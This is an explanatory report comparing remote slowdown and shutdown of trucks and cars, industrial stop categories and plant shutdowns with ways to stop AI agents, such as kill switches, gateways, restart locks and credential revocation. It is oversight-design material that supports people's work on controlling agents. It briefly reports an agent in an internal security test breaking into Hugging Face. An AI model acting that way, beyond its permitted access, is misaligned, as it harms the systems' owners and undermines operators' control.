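# Remote slowdown and shutdown of fleet vehicles as a model for stopping AI agents

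## Remote vehicle shutdown, AI agents and the comparison between them

Remote vehicle shutdown removes power from a moving vehicle over a wireless link, so that it stops and nobody can restart it without permission. Trucking companies adopted it mainly against thieves and hijackers. AI agents are AI models connected to tools and permissions that let them take actions rather than only produce text. They pose a similar problem, in that an operator wants to stop a machine that is acting somewhere else. The trucking practice is about twenty years older and engineers have measured it on test tracks, so it is a candidate model for stopping agents.

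*Vehicle Immobilization Technologies* (2007), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study for the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US agency for truck and bus safety, describes a hijacking that ended in a remote shutdown. It was then the only corroborated real-world shutdown of a moving truck in the United States. Some time before late 2007, hijackers seized a truck belonging to a large American carrier of flammable liquids. The driver set off the truck's alert before being put in the trunk of a car. Following their protocol, managers at the carrier tried to reach the driver and, when they failed, moved on to the shutdown procedure. They worked with the police and stopped the truck once it was clear that the driver was not in danger. The hijacker found that the truck would no longer accelerate, abandoned it and got away. The truck's route would have taken it past a hospital,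 and nobody knows whether that was a coincidence. The police recovered the truck and its cargo, together worth about $250,000.

The agent example is hypothetical, though products that do this work are on the market. Suppose a finance department gives an agent forty approved supplier invoices to pay. During the twenty-third payment, an operator notices that several suppliers' bank details changed overnight and presses stop. Twenty-two payments have gone out, the twenty-third has been submitted through a supplier's payment portal but not confirmed, and seventeen have not been started. The agent has stopped, but the twenty-two payments are still on their way to whoever owns those accounts. Anyone who restarts the job needs to find out whether the twenty-third payment went through before trying it again.

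The software in this example is ordinary for late 2026. *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (Bacudo, 2026) describes agents that can read invoices, match them against purchase orders, execute payouts and ask a human when a decision falls outside preset limits. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October the payments companies BILL, Visa and Billtrust announced a live pilot in which agents start and complete approved invoice payments through supplier portals.

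### Fleet telematics, disabling and shutdown

Fleet telematics is the equipment and services that report a vehicle's position and condition to its operator over a wireless link and can carry commands back. Much of the early interest was in the reporting. *Fleet Safety & Security Through Telematics* (2002) described the technology as a way for truck and bus fleets to check in real time that drivers followed safety and security procedures. Tyco Integrated Security later sold a system that also let fleets control their trucks. It could slow a truck that had left its route and might be stolen, and managers could use it to set a truck's top speed remotely. Heavy Duty Trucking quoted Don Hsieh, a marketing director at Tyco, as saying that telematics information was now "actionable."

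The Oak Ridge researchers found largely the same components in every vendor's product. An electronic device in the engine compartment can limit acceleration, throttle or power, or switch the engine off. A keypad or card reader in the cab identifies the driver. A satellite or cellular link connects the truck to the vendor's computers, and a GPS receiver supplies the location. The device is generally active by default, so the truck will not start until an authorised driver deactivates it. This is stricter than a stop button on a machine that otherwise runs freely, because the driver must obtain permission to move each time.

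*Vehicle disabling* prevents a vehicle's next start. If a dispatcher sends the command while a truck is moving, nothing happens until the driver switches off the engine and tries to start it again. *Vehicle shutdown* cuts power to a moving vehicle so that it comes to a stop, and then prevents a restart. Every system with shutdown therefore includes disabling, but many systems offer only disabling. *Depowering* limits engine power or throttle while leaving the engine running. Older documents use these terms inconsistently, even within one agency. FMCSA's product guide uses "disabling" for both blocking a start and slowing a truck in transit.

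A carjacking in Visalia, California, in October 2009 shows an ignition block and a remote slowdown used in sequence, though on a private vehicle. A man took a Tahoe at gunpoint that was equipped with OnStar, General Motors' subscription service for emergencies and navigation. According to Automotive Fleet, OnStar's advisers located the vehicle and first blocked its ignition, so that the thief could not restart it if he parked before the police found him. Officers asked for the slowdown only once they had the Tahoe in sight. The Los Angeles Times' *OnStar stops truck that was carjacked at gunpoint* (2009) reports that OnStar's president put the time from notification to stop at 16 minutes. The thief ran but was soon in custody. Blocking the ignition put nobody on the road at risk, so OnStar could do it early and with little information, whereas slowing a car in traffic required someone who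 could see the traffic.

American agencies took up both techniques after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because officials feared that terrorists would use fuel and chemical shipments as weapons. FMCSA cited four incidents from two months of 2002. A propane driver in the United States drove off with a 3,000-gallon truck and threatened to use it as a bomb against President Bush. An attacker in Djerba, Tunisia, ignited a truckload of liquefied natural gas in front of a synagogue and killed 17 people, by the agency's count. Armed men near Mexico City stole ten tons of cyanide. In Israel, an explosive charge set a loaded tanker on fire inside the country's largest fuel depot.

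By March 2002 a Florida company, SCI International, had announced a system that could cut the fuel to the engine of any hazardous-cargo truck that left its planned route or drove too fast, according to Work Truck's *Fleet Security System Monitors And Disables Hijacked Trucks* (2002). In November 2003 another company, Satellite Security Systems, worked with the California Highway Patrol to demonstrate the remote shutdown of a fully loaded petrochemical tanker while it was moving. The company sent the command by satellite from its headquarters 530 miles away and said it disabled the truck in seconds, according to its announcement in Satellite Today's *S3 Shuts Down Tanker Truck Using Satellite Communications* (2003).

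FMCSA meanwhile ran a field test of tracking and security equipment, planned for 100 hazardous-cargo trucks. The equipment packages cost roughly $800 to $3,500 per vehicle. FMCSA concluded that panic buttons, driver identification and vehicle disabling could add security. Congress then called for more testing, which led to the Oak Ridge study. The researchers sent questionnaires to 28 companies and research organisations, and six vendors showed their products on a test track in South Carolina. An early conclusion, which came from the truckers, was that they generally preferred to prevent a theft before the truck was under way. Checking the driver at the start was "the first and most important line of defense", and stopping a moving truck was for the rare case when that check failed or a hijacker got around it. The same ordering for AI agents would prioritise limits on what an agent may do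 over any stop button, which is a useful corrective to the attention stop buttons get.

### What an AI agent consists of, and what stopping it could mean

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, described agentic AI systems as ones that "can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision". That is a fair description of what agents are for. Looking at an agent's parts helps explain how it stops.

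The *model* is the trained network. It receives text (or images) and produces text, including requests such as "pay invoice 23", but it cannot pay anything by itself. The *runtime* is the software that supplies the model with information, passes its requests to tools or refuses them, and feeds back the results, repeating this until the job is done. The *tools* are whatever the runtime can reach, here the supplier portals, the company's e-mail and its purchase-order database. *Credentials* are the passwords, keys and tokens that make those tools accept a request. An *instance* is one running copy of the whole arrangement. The finance department could have ten instances working on ten batches, all using the same model.

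An operator can intervene at any of these parts, and the result depends on which one. In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike launched a product that blocks an agent's link to its model. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), it does this through an AI gateway, a checkpoint between a company's agents and the models they use, while controls over devices, cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers were still in development. The block leaves the agent's code in place. In the invoice example, there would be no payment twenty-four, because the agent could not request it without the model. The payment already in the portal would be unaffected.

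Stopping at the runtime gives finer control. Every request passes through the runtime before it reaches a tool, so the runtime can block payments while still letting the agent read records, or let the agent finish and log invoice twenty-three before blocking the next one. This makes it the natural place for partial restrictions. But the control runs in the same software as the agent, so the stop may fail if the runtime is faulty or an attacker has compromised it.

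OpenAI distinguished between halting one category of an agent's actions, for instance by revoking access to financial credentials, and ending the agent's operation altogether. An agent without its payment credentials is still running and can still send e-mail. The operator may want this, for example so that the agent can keep writing to suppliers, or it may be a serious oversight. How selective the operator can be depends on how the company assigned the credentials. According to the summary of PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), a company that gives one AI access to e-mail, procurement, accounting and payments "can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity". That warning is about fraud and error, but a single identity also makes it harder to stop an agent selectively, because revoking it removes all of the agent's access at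 once.

An operator stopping an AI agent has to decide how much to stop, a choice a truck dispatcher does not face because a truck is one object in one place. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes an "Agent Kill Switch" sold by MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, with which an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. Halting one of ten instances leaves the other nine working, and any helper agents that the first one started may also continue. Switching off hardware does not solve this either, because there is "no single plug to pull," in Axios' phrase, when a large AI system runs across many machines.

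### Matching the terms

Most of the trucking vocabulary has a plausible counterpart for agents.

| Term | On a truck | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling | Blocks the next start; a moving truck keeps moving | Blocks new launches; running instances carry on |
| Shutdown | Takes power from a moving truck and blocks a restart | Halts a running instance and blocks its relaunch |
| Depowering | Limits throttle or power with the engine on | Limits the rate or size of actions while the agent keeps working |
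| Restart lock | Holds the truck until an authorised person lifts it | Keeps the agent off until an authorised person reinstates it |
| Grace period | Fixed time between warning the driver and enforcing the stop | Fixed time between warning users, or the agent, and enforcing the stop |
| Safe state | For example, standing clear of traffic with the brakes on | For example, no payment half-made and a complete record of the rest |
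| Stop channel | The wireless link, with the people and keys that can use it | The control panel or gateway, with the people and keys that can use it |
| Lease | Permission to keep driving that lapses when contact is lost for a set time | Permission to keep acting that lapses unless someone renews it |

The restart lock carries over to AI agents almost unchanged. *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (Subin, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike's product blocks a stopped agent from relaunching and leaves the decision to reinstate it to a human. The safe state is harder to carry over. When a dispatcher slows a truck, a person in the cab can still steer it to the shoulder, and even a hijacker has good reason to do so. An agent has no equivalent of that person. If the stop cuts off its model, it also removes the only component keeping track of the task, so some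 other program or person has to deal with invoice twenty-three.

### Two questions

Stopping AI agents became a pressing issue in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent in an internal security test had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Companies were soon selling ways to stop agents, including MuleSoft's and CrowdStrike's switches and Nvidia's Sentry. Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of its crossing a security boundary, according to *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026). Congress has two relevant bills before it, the AI Kill Switch Act and a broader oversight bill called the FRONTIER Act. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

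People who discuss stopping AI already borrow terms from machinery. Axios' reporters speak of emergency brakes, and CrowdStrike's chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, compares the company's switch to a circuit breaker. Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the Kill Switch Act, came close to this report's subject in a statement quoted by CFO Dive, where he gave "executing financial transactions or controlling transportation systems" as examples of what AI now does. These are passing remarks. The trucking studies were done years before today's agents existed, and the work on agents does not draw on them, so a detailed comparison requires reading the two literatures side by side.

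The first of two questions is whether an operator should slow an agent before halting it. A *graded stop* removes speed or permissions in stages, while an *abrupt halt* happens in one step and leaves no time to finish, save or hand over work. An insurance broker told the Oak Ridge researchers that insurers favour controlled slowing for trucks because it lowers the risk of liability. In AI, opinion and practice are split. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has regulators consider a graduated scheme that starts with throttling, while Bernard told CNBC that CrowdStrike's stop is "very binary". Either approach could be right for some agents, because a slow stop allows time for both legitimate and fraudulent payments to clear.

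The other question is who should control the stop channel. By 2007, trucking had two arrangements. In one, the carrier's own dispatcher sends the command and the vendor's computers only relay it. In the other, a control centre sends it, but only after police officers have the truck in view and judge that it is safe to stop. More parties could control the stop channel for an AI agent: the user, the company that deploys it, the developer of the model, the owner of the data centre and, if the bill passes, the Department of Homeland Security. Each of them could stop an agent that is working properly as well as one that is doing harm, and so could anyone who stole their keys.

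## How a moving truck is slowed and stopped from a distance

In the systems that trucking companies have used or tested, a truck takes from a little over a minute to about twenty minutes to stop after its operator sends the order. Part of that time passes before the equipment acts on the engine, because the order has to cross a network and the equipment generally sounds an alarm in the cab first.

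### From the dispatcher's screen to the engine compartment

In the remote-shutdown systems that Oak Ridge researchers surveyed for FMCSA, the dispatcher selects the truck on a screen and presses a button. This sends a message to the vendor's computers, which relay it over a cellular or satellite network to a communications unit on the truck. The unit passes the message to an electronic device in the engine compartment, which sounds an alarm, waits for an interval that differs between products, and then restricts the engine or shuts it off.

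Position reports and status messages come back along the same route. The first version of a product from Automotive Wireless, a Michigan vendor, used a pager network that carried messages only to the truck, so the sender could not tell where the truck was or whether the engine had stopped. The command was of little use unless someone was watching the truck. The researchers' best practices include having the device send a message when immobilisation starts and another when it ends.

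The network adds delay. On a parked truck belonging to the carrier Celadon, the engine shut off about 80 seconds after the order went out by satellite. The researchers considered this only slightly longer than the times they saw with cellular links.

### Downshifting, throttle limits and brake air

FMCSA's product guide lists three ways a dispatcher can gradually slow a truck: downshifting, limiting the throttle and bleeding air from the brakes.

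Downshifting puts the truck in a lower gear, in which the engine has to turn faster for the same road speed. The engine's resistance slows the truck, which cannot regain its earlier speed because the engine has a maximum speed. A throttle limit instead caps the power the driver can get by pressing the accelerator. The engine keeps running, so it still powers the steering assist and the compressor for the air brakes.

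Bleeding air from a heavy truck's brake system applies its parking brakes. Strong springs push these brakes on, and air pressure holds the springs back until the air escapes. Bleeding the brakes can stop a truck that is rolling downhill, which a throttle limit cannot do, but a fast loss of pressure may also lock the wheels. The vendors who demonstrated moving shutdowns for the Oak Ridge study all slowed their vehicles through the engine or its controls instead.

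Companies used different methods to slow and stop a truck remotely. GlenHugh Enterprise repeatedly closed and reopened the fuel line, which brought the truck to a slow, rather jerky stop. BSM Wireless first held the engine at idle, so that the accelerator had no effect, then shut the engine off once the truck had slowed to about 15 mph. MAGTEC, a Canadian company, imposed a speed ceiling and lowered it in steps. The accelerator still worked below the ceiling, and the steering and brakes worked throughout. If the truck was on a downhill slope and not slowing, the device restored the accelerator so that the driver could change gear.

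Celadon used MAGTEC's device with very gentle settings. Its truck slowed to 10 mph in seven 45-second steps, taking about five minutes, and could then continue at that speed for another fifteen minutes before the engine shut off. The researchers estimated that a truck with such a fifteen-minute crawl would cover 4.7 to 4.9 miles on flat ground. An operator can change the settings over the air, even during a shutdown, and the same equipment could then stop a truck in less than a mile.

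### The restart lock

A remote shutdown would delay a thief by only a few minutes if he could restart the engine with the key. According to FMCSA's guide, some systems therefore lock the brakes after the truck has stopped, and others keep the engine from restarting for a certain time. A timed lock, however, expires even if no one has recovered the truck. The systems on the Oak Ridge test track held the vehicle until someone released it, either remotely or at the vehicle.

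In the system from Wireless Matrix, one vendor in the study, either the driver or the call centre could start a shutdown, with the call centre acting on its own or for the carrier. Only the call centre could re-enable the truck. This seems sensible, because a mistaken stop usually just causes a delay, while a mistaken restart could give a hijacker control of the truck again. But the call centre has to act quickly, since a stopped truck may be blocking a road or bridge, and the researchers included quick recovery in their best practices for safety.

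### The track tests of February 2007

The Oak Ridge team ran its tests for FMCSA on 27 February 2007 at the Laurens Proving Grounds, a Michelin site in South Carolina. One researcher rode in a highway patrol car behind the test vehicle and ordered the shutdown by radio at a roughly random moment on a straight stretch. Another sat in the cab. A GPS logger recorded position and speed ten times a second, and the team used stopwatches to time the alarm and the loss of power. After the vehicle stopped, the driver tried to restart it to check that the lock held. The researcher in the patrol car then ordered the release, and the team timed that too.

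The vendors and their customers supplied the vehicles and drivers. The moving tests used a 20,000 lb school bus, two 26,000 lb trucks and two 30,000 lb trucks. For products that shut the engine off completely, the plan called for a first run at 10 to 15 mph to see whether the driver could still control the vehicle. No vehicle failed this check, and the main runs followed at roughly 25 to 40 mph. For safety reasons, the team did not test at highway speed.

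These conditions were favorable for the technology. The track was flat and empty, and the drivers knew a shutdown was coming. The vehicles were also light for trucks. A loaded tractor-trailer can weigh 80,000 lb on American interstates, and a heavier truck generally coasts farther.

### One bus run in detail

Satellite Security Systems, which said in 2003 that it had disabled a moving tanker in seconds, demonstrated its engine cut on the school bus. The second run is the easiest to follow because the bus held an almost constant speed until the engine went off. The researchers measured the times and speeds below. The distances are calculated by multiplying each time interval by the average of its starting and ending speeds.

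| Interval | Time after the order | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to alarm | 0 to 9 s | 27.9 to 28.4 mph | 370 ft |
| Alarm to engine cut | 9 to 38 s | 28.4 mph | 1,210 ft |
| Engine cut to braking | 38 to 72 s | 28.4 to 8.3 mph | 915 ft |
| Braking to standstill | 72 to 78 s | 8.3 to 0 mph | 35 ft |

The bus travelled about 2,530 ft in all, nearly half a mile. It covered about 1,580 ft of that, or 62%, before the engine responded.

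Once the engine was off, the bus slowed gently, losing 20.1 mph in 34 seconds, a deceleration of 0.87 ft/s². The driver braked briefly at the end, slowing the bus at about 2 ft/s², but only because the researcher in the cab asked for it to save time. Without braking, the researchers calculated, the bus would have rolled on until 1 minute 44 seconds after the order and covered 2,700 ft. That distance is the more useful figure for security, because a hijacker who wants to get as far as possible would presumably not brake.

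At a speed *v*, a vehicle stops in a distance of roughly *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *t* is the delay before the engine responds and *a* is the deceleration afterwards. For the bus without braking, the first term was about 1,580 ft, and the coasting after the engine cut was about 1,120 ft. At this speed, a vendor could shorten the stop more by halving the delay, which would save about 790 ft, than by doubling the deceleration, which would save about 560 ft and make the stop rougher.

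Coasting makes up a larger share of the stopping distance at higher speeds, because the coasting distance grows with the square of *v* and the delay distance only in proportion to *v*. With the bus's delay and deceleration, the two distances are equal at about 45 mph. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since air resistance increases with speed, but nobody measured it.

### Cutting the engine and reducing its power

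International Truck and Engine demonstrated three levels of intervention on one truck, so its runs are the best comparison in the FMCSA study. In the first run, the system shut the engine off outright. In the second, it applied what the company called a severe, 75% depowering and then shut the engine off. In the third, it applied an extreme depowering that left the truck crawling.

| | Engine cut | 75% depowering | Extreme depowering |
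|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at the order | 34.3 mph | 33.2 mph | 32.1 mph |
| Alarm | 7 s | 8 s | 10 s |
| Power reduction begins | – | 18 s | 19 s |
| Engine cut | 54 s, at 31.2 mph | 72 s, at 25.9 mph | – |
| Standstill | 79 s | 87 s | 194 s, after about two minutes near 5 mph |
| Average deceleration | 1.87 ft/s² | 0.75 ft/s² | 1.10 ft/s² |
| Time to re-enable | 4 min 51 s | 13 s | 27 s |

The engine cut produced the fastest deceleration of any run that day. The truck stopped only 25 seconds and 603 ft after the cut. But the whole run took 3,330 ft, so the truck had covered more than 80% of that distance before the cut.

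Extreme depowering took effect much sooner, 19 seconds after the order, and had slowed the truck to 5 mph by second 54. In the first run, the engine shut off at second 54, with the truck still going 31 mph. By the same calculation as for the bus, the depowered truck had traveled about 1,800 ft by then and the other about 2,700 ft. The depowered truck then crept on until the driver braked, so it took longer to stop completely. Depowering is still preferable if the concern is a collision, since a truck does far less damage at 5 mph than at 31 mph.

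The 75% depowering slowed the truck surprisingly little, by only about 9 mph in 54 seconds, an average deceleration of 0.25 ft/s². The 0.75 ft/s² in the table is higher because it includes the last fifteen seconds, when the engine was off and the truck lost its remaining 26 mph. The truck traveled a reported 4,230 ft during this run. A partial reduction in power can evidently leave a vehicle with most of its speed, and an operator who had not tested the setting might not know this.

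The study's conclusions make depowering look slower than it was. They give an average of 30 seconds from the order to the start of the shutdown for systems that cut the engine, and 64 seconds for systems that degrade its performance. But 64 seconds is the average of 54, 72 and 67 seconds, and the first two are the times at which International's truck lost its engine completely. Its power had begun to drop after 18 or 19 seconds. These delays matter because a truck at 60 mph covers half a mile in 30 seconds.

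### How far the lesson about delay holds

The other vendors' results support the point about delay, but less strongly. Excluding the runs with deliberately gradual slowing, the vehicles covered about 45% to 82% of their unbraked stopping distance before the engine responded, with BSM's and GlenHugh's trucks at the lower end. GlenHugh's truck went through a curve as its engine shut down and decelerated at only 0.35 ft/s². At that rate, it would have needed 7,000 ft to stop without braking, more than half of it after the shutdown began, so the rate of slowing mattered at least as much as the delay.

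A delay also gives the driver time to act before the truck slows. In one of BSM's runs, the order went out when the truck was traveling at 34 mph. The engine dropped to idle 36 seconds later, when the truck was traveling at 39 mph.

BSM also ran a test with a geofence, a virtual boundary whose coordinates were stored on the truck. When the truck crossed the boundary, the device acted without waiting for a message, and the engine responded after 6 seconds instead of 36. The calculated stopping distance without braking was 1,750 ft, compared with 4,220 ft for the run just described. The truck was also moving more slowly, at 26 mph, so the two distances are not directly comparable, but about 1,700 ft of the difference was distance traveled before the engine responded.

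The same sum applies roughly to an AI agent, with actions in place of feet. The first term is whatever the agent does between the order and when the stop takes effect, and the second is whatever it has already set in motion. An agent that submits a payment every ten seconds would submit three or four more during the bus's 38-second delay, even if it stopped instantly once the order reached it.

### Control after the engine stops, and the release

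If cutting the engine and depowering it stop a truck in similar times, the main reason to prefer depowering is that the driver keeps more control. When the engine stops, the air compressor stops too, so the brakes have only the air left in their reservoir. The steering also loses its power assistance. None of the test vehicles became hard to handle, but the FMCSA study warned that a loaded truck might be difficult to steer through even a moderately sharp curve. The study recommended reducing a vehicle's performance over cutting its power, partly for this reason and partly because an operator can cancel a gradual shutdown after it has begun.

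Releasing the vehicles afterwards was usually quick. The school bus restarted 14 to 19 seconds after the order, and the average for all the remote releases was 52 seconds. Some took much longer. International's truck needed almost five minutes after its engine cut. In a run that Qualcomm controlled through MAGTEC's device, a communication delay caused the driver's code to fail five times. The device treated the failures as tampering and locked again until the central system sent a second message. The driver waited nine and a half minutes, even though this was a track test and everyone present wanted the truck to start.

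### OnStar's Stolen Vehicle Slowdown

General Motors brought depowering to private cars soon afterwards, and owners could opt out. Automotive Fleet's *New OnStar Capability to Assist in Stolen Vehicle Recovery* (2007) reported a plan to offer Stolen Vehicle Slowdown on nearly 1.7 million vehicles of the 2009 model year. By the launch in October 2008 the figure was "more than a million", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OnStar Announces Stolen Vehicle Slowdown Technology* (2008).

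PursuitResponse, a website about police pursuits, sets out the procedure:

1. The owner reports the theft to the police, then calls OnStar and asks for help.
2. An OnStar adviser locates the car by GPS and tells the police where it is. On some models the adviser also blocks the ignition.
3. When officers have the car in clear sight, the adviser makes its exterior lights flash, and the officers confirm that they are looking at the right one.
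4. When the officers say that conditions are suitable, the adviser sends the command to reduce engine power. The steering and brakes keep working, so the driver can pull over.
5. After the arrest, OnStar re-enables the car if the police ask for it, and someone can drive it away.

The flashing lights help identify the right vehicle. GPS is not precise enough to pick one car out of a line of traffic, and slowing the wrong one would endanger an unsuspecting driver. This problem could not arise on the test track, where there was only one vehicle to stop. The 2007 announcement included only a promise of unspecified "safeguards" against it.

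In a real case, the steps that people carry out take most of the time. OnStar needed 16 minutes from the first call to stop the car in the Visalia carjacking, which *High-speed chase ends when OnStar halts stolen SUV* (Krisher, 2009) describes as the first chase the service ended. The school bus stopped within two minutes of the order in every run. Locating the car and getting officers behind it accounted for much of the difference.

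Two cases from 2026 took longer still. In Nebraska in September, a State Patrol aircraft followed a stolen Suburban into the town of Crete before police had OnStar disable it. Officers arrested the driver about two hours after the theft was reported (Vail, 2026, *NSP Aircraft, OnStar Used to Capture Suspect in Lincoln Kidnapping Investigation*). In Wisconsin in July, officers lost a speeding SUV once, then abandoned a second chase because the driving was too reckless. They identified the SUV as stolen and had OnStar disable it during a third pursuit, just over an hour after the first began (Raflik, 2026, *Law enforcement team with On Star to bring high speed pursuit*). Officers took the two juveniles inside into custody. Without the slowdown, they would have had to continue a dangerous chase or let the SUV go again.

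OnStar uses the slowdown sparingly. About five years after the launch, it carried out five to seven a month, according to Automotive Fleet. In 2007, it received about 700 requests a month to locate stolen vehicles. If that number stayed roughly the same, about one request in a hundred ended in a slowdown. GM's current support page, *About OnStar Stolen Vehicle Assistance*, still lists the slowdown alongside the ignition block.

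### Products that only block the next start

Fleet operators could also buy systems that stopped a moving vehicle. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Cadec Software-Based Remote-Engine Shutdown Technology* (2009) describes one for trucks and motor coaches that used software to slow the vehicle and then stop it. Cadec, the vendor, said hardware cut-offs tended to force an abrupt stop. The Oak Ridge measurements give this claim little support for engine cuts, since the school bus took more than half a minute to lose 20 mph. The driver does, however, abruptly lose power assistance for the steering and brakes.

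Two products now on sale avoid the problem by not shutting off a running engine. Verizon Connect puts a relay, an electrically operated switch, on the vehicle's starter, which cuts the starter's power once the ignition is off. The system records who requested the block and why, but does not work on electric or hybrid vehicles. Motive's *Engine Immobilizer Overview* describes a similar relay, which prevents starts "without causing abrupt vehicle stops".

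Verizon Connect says it waits until the vehicle has parked for driver safety. Trackn, a distributor of tracking devices, had made the same choice by the time of the Oak Ridge study for FMCSA. It told the researchers that its equipment could be set up to shut down a moving vehicle, but that it had never offered this and did not support it because of the safety issues. Close to 300,000 of these devices were then in use, mostly in passenger cars and small fleets, while MAGTEC's remote slowdown had not yet been used in a real situation.

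The relay also makes sense as engineering, although the vendors do not make this argument. Because an engine needs its starter only to start, a failed relay or a command sent to the wrong vehicle can at worst leave a parked vehicle unable to start. A network delay of a minute rarely matters either. But the relay cannot stop a vehicle whose engine is already running, so a thief who leaves the engine on can keep driving until the fuel runs out. An equivalent block on AI agents would likewise have no effect on an agent that runs for days until it needed to restart.

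## Why a stopped machine is not always a safe one

A *safe state* is a condition in which people can leave a machine without it causing further harm. Switching a machine off often puts it in a safe state, as with a truck parked in a depot, but some machines are safe only while part of them keeps running.

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to supply them with air. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, recounts that the lead locomotive caught fire and firefighters shut off its fuel and the electrical breakers in its cab, as the railway's instructions directed. With the locomotive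 off, the air leaked away, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

Shutting down the burning locomotive was the right response to the fire, but it was dangerous because the train was on a hill. On level track it would probably have done no harm. The design of the brakes mattered too. Unlike the train's brakes, a heavy truck's parking brakes hold when they lose air. The Canadian regulator's orders after the disaster therefore dealt with how railways secure stopped trains. One order banned leaving a locomotive unattended on main track while it was coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

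### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power. *Stop Categories*, by the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, describes the three types. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a halt in a controlled way and then removes the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on.

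A Category 0 stop suits a level conveyor belt carrying boxes, because friction soon stops the belt and nothing falls. The machine may still coast for a while, so the industrial equipment maker Schneider Electric warns people to stay out of the working area until it stops. The school bus in the Oak Ridge tests had the same problem on a larger scale.

A robot arm shows why category 1 exists. If the arm loses power immediately, each joint brakes as fast as it can, and Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns that the arm can then deviate from its programmed path. It might hit something it would otherwise have avoided. In a category 1 stop, the motors keep the arm on its path until it stands still. But this stop relies on the controller for a little longer, and the company uses category 0 when the safety-related parts of the control system have a fault.

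Category 2 suits a milling machine that pauses while an operator changes its mode. The motors hold the tool in position so that work can resume from the same point. Because they could also move the tool again at any moment, wenglor's *Stop Category* rules out this type for stopping a machine in danger. According to a passage of the standard that the motor manufacturer JVL reproduces, an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine. An operator therefore cannot tell from the words "emergency stop" on a button whether the machine will lose power at once or finish a controlled movement first.

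Even an escalator may need two kinds of stop. Perez notes that in Washington's Metro, a "glide stop" brought an escalator gently to rest within 60 inches when there was no emergency. The emergency button stopped it at once, which can throw riders off their feet. That risk is worth taking when the steps have caught someone's clothing, but not for a routine stop at closing time.

### Shutting down a chemical plant

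Choosing a category is not enough for a chemical plant, because its parts depend on one another. Perez calls the procedure for stopping one a *sequenced shutdown*. A refinery or reactor holds material under pressure, at high temperature or in the middle of a reaction, and the running process keeps these conditions under control.

In a reactor where two chemicals give off heat as they combine, cooling water carries the heat away. Cutting all the power stops the feed pumps, but it also stops the cooling pumps and the stirrer. The chemicals already in the vessel keep reacting. The temperature rises, which speeds up the reaction and produces more heat, until the vessel bursts or vents toxic gas, causing the release the shutdown was meant to prevent. A safer order is to stop the feed first, keep cooling and stirring until the reaction dies down, lower the pressure, and turn off the cooling pumps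 last.

Engineers work out this order in advance and build part of it into a *safety instrumented system*, a set of sensors, logic and valves that takes the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. In a common arrangement, a loss of power or signal also sends the plant towards that state. This default seems to have exposed an attack in 2017, when malware later named Triton accidentally shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had built it to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and investigators found it only because of the shutdown.

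The sequence is useless if nobody starts it. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. A release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic gas, killed four workers. Besides relying on people to interpret alarms, plants have relief valves and physical containment in case the earlier protections fail.

Perez points out that under American workplace law, a federal court that halts an operation because of imminent danger must let the operator stop "in a safe and orderly manner". An order to evacuate everyone at once could remove the people who know how to shut the plant down.

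### Stopping one train among many

A stopped train can be a hazard to the train behind it until warnings are in place. Under the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway, if a train stopped on the line, the guard at the rear had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner. On the way he clipped detonators to the rail at a quarter of a mile, half a mile and three-quarters of a mile. These were small explosive charges that went off under a wheel to warn the next driver.

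Faster trains needed longer distances to brake, so walking far enough along the track to warn them became impractical. Crews later used radio and lineside telephones, or clipped a wire across both rails, which made the signalling system treat the section as occupied and turn the protecting signals to danger.

On current trains, the effect of a passenger alarm depends on where the train is. Pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Perez explains that between stations it only alerts the driver, who can stop at once or first bring the train to a platform where people can get out. If there is smoke in a carriage, moving for another minute may be safer than stopping in a tunnel.

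This design can fail the passengers even when the equipment works. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, an electrical fault in a motor filled a carriage with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out at the ends of the carriages onto the track. At Clapham Common in 2023, around 100 passengers also got themselves out of a train, which was partly in a tunnel. Both trains were stationary, but the passengers left because they thought they were trapped in a fire.

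### The minimum risk manoeuvre

Driverless cars are both vehicles and AI systems, and they often have to reach a safe state without a driver's help. A *minimum risk manoeuvre* (or *minimal risk manoeuvre*) automatically brings the car to a stop when it cannot continue normally. The state it ends in is called a *minimal risk condition*.

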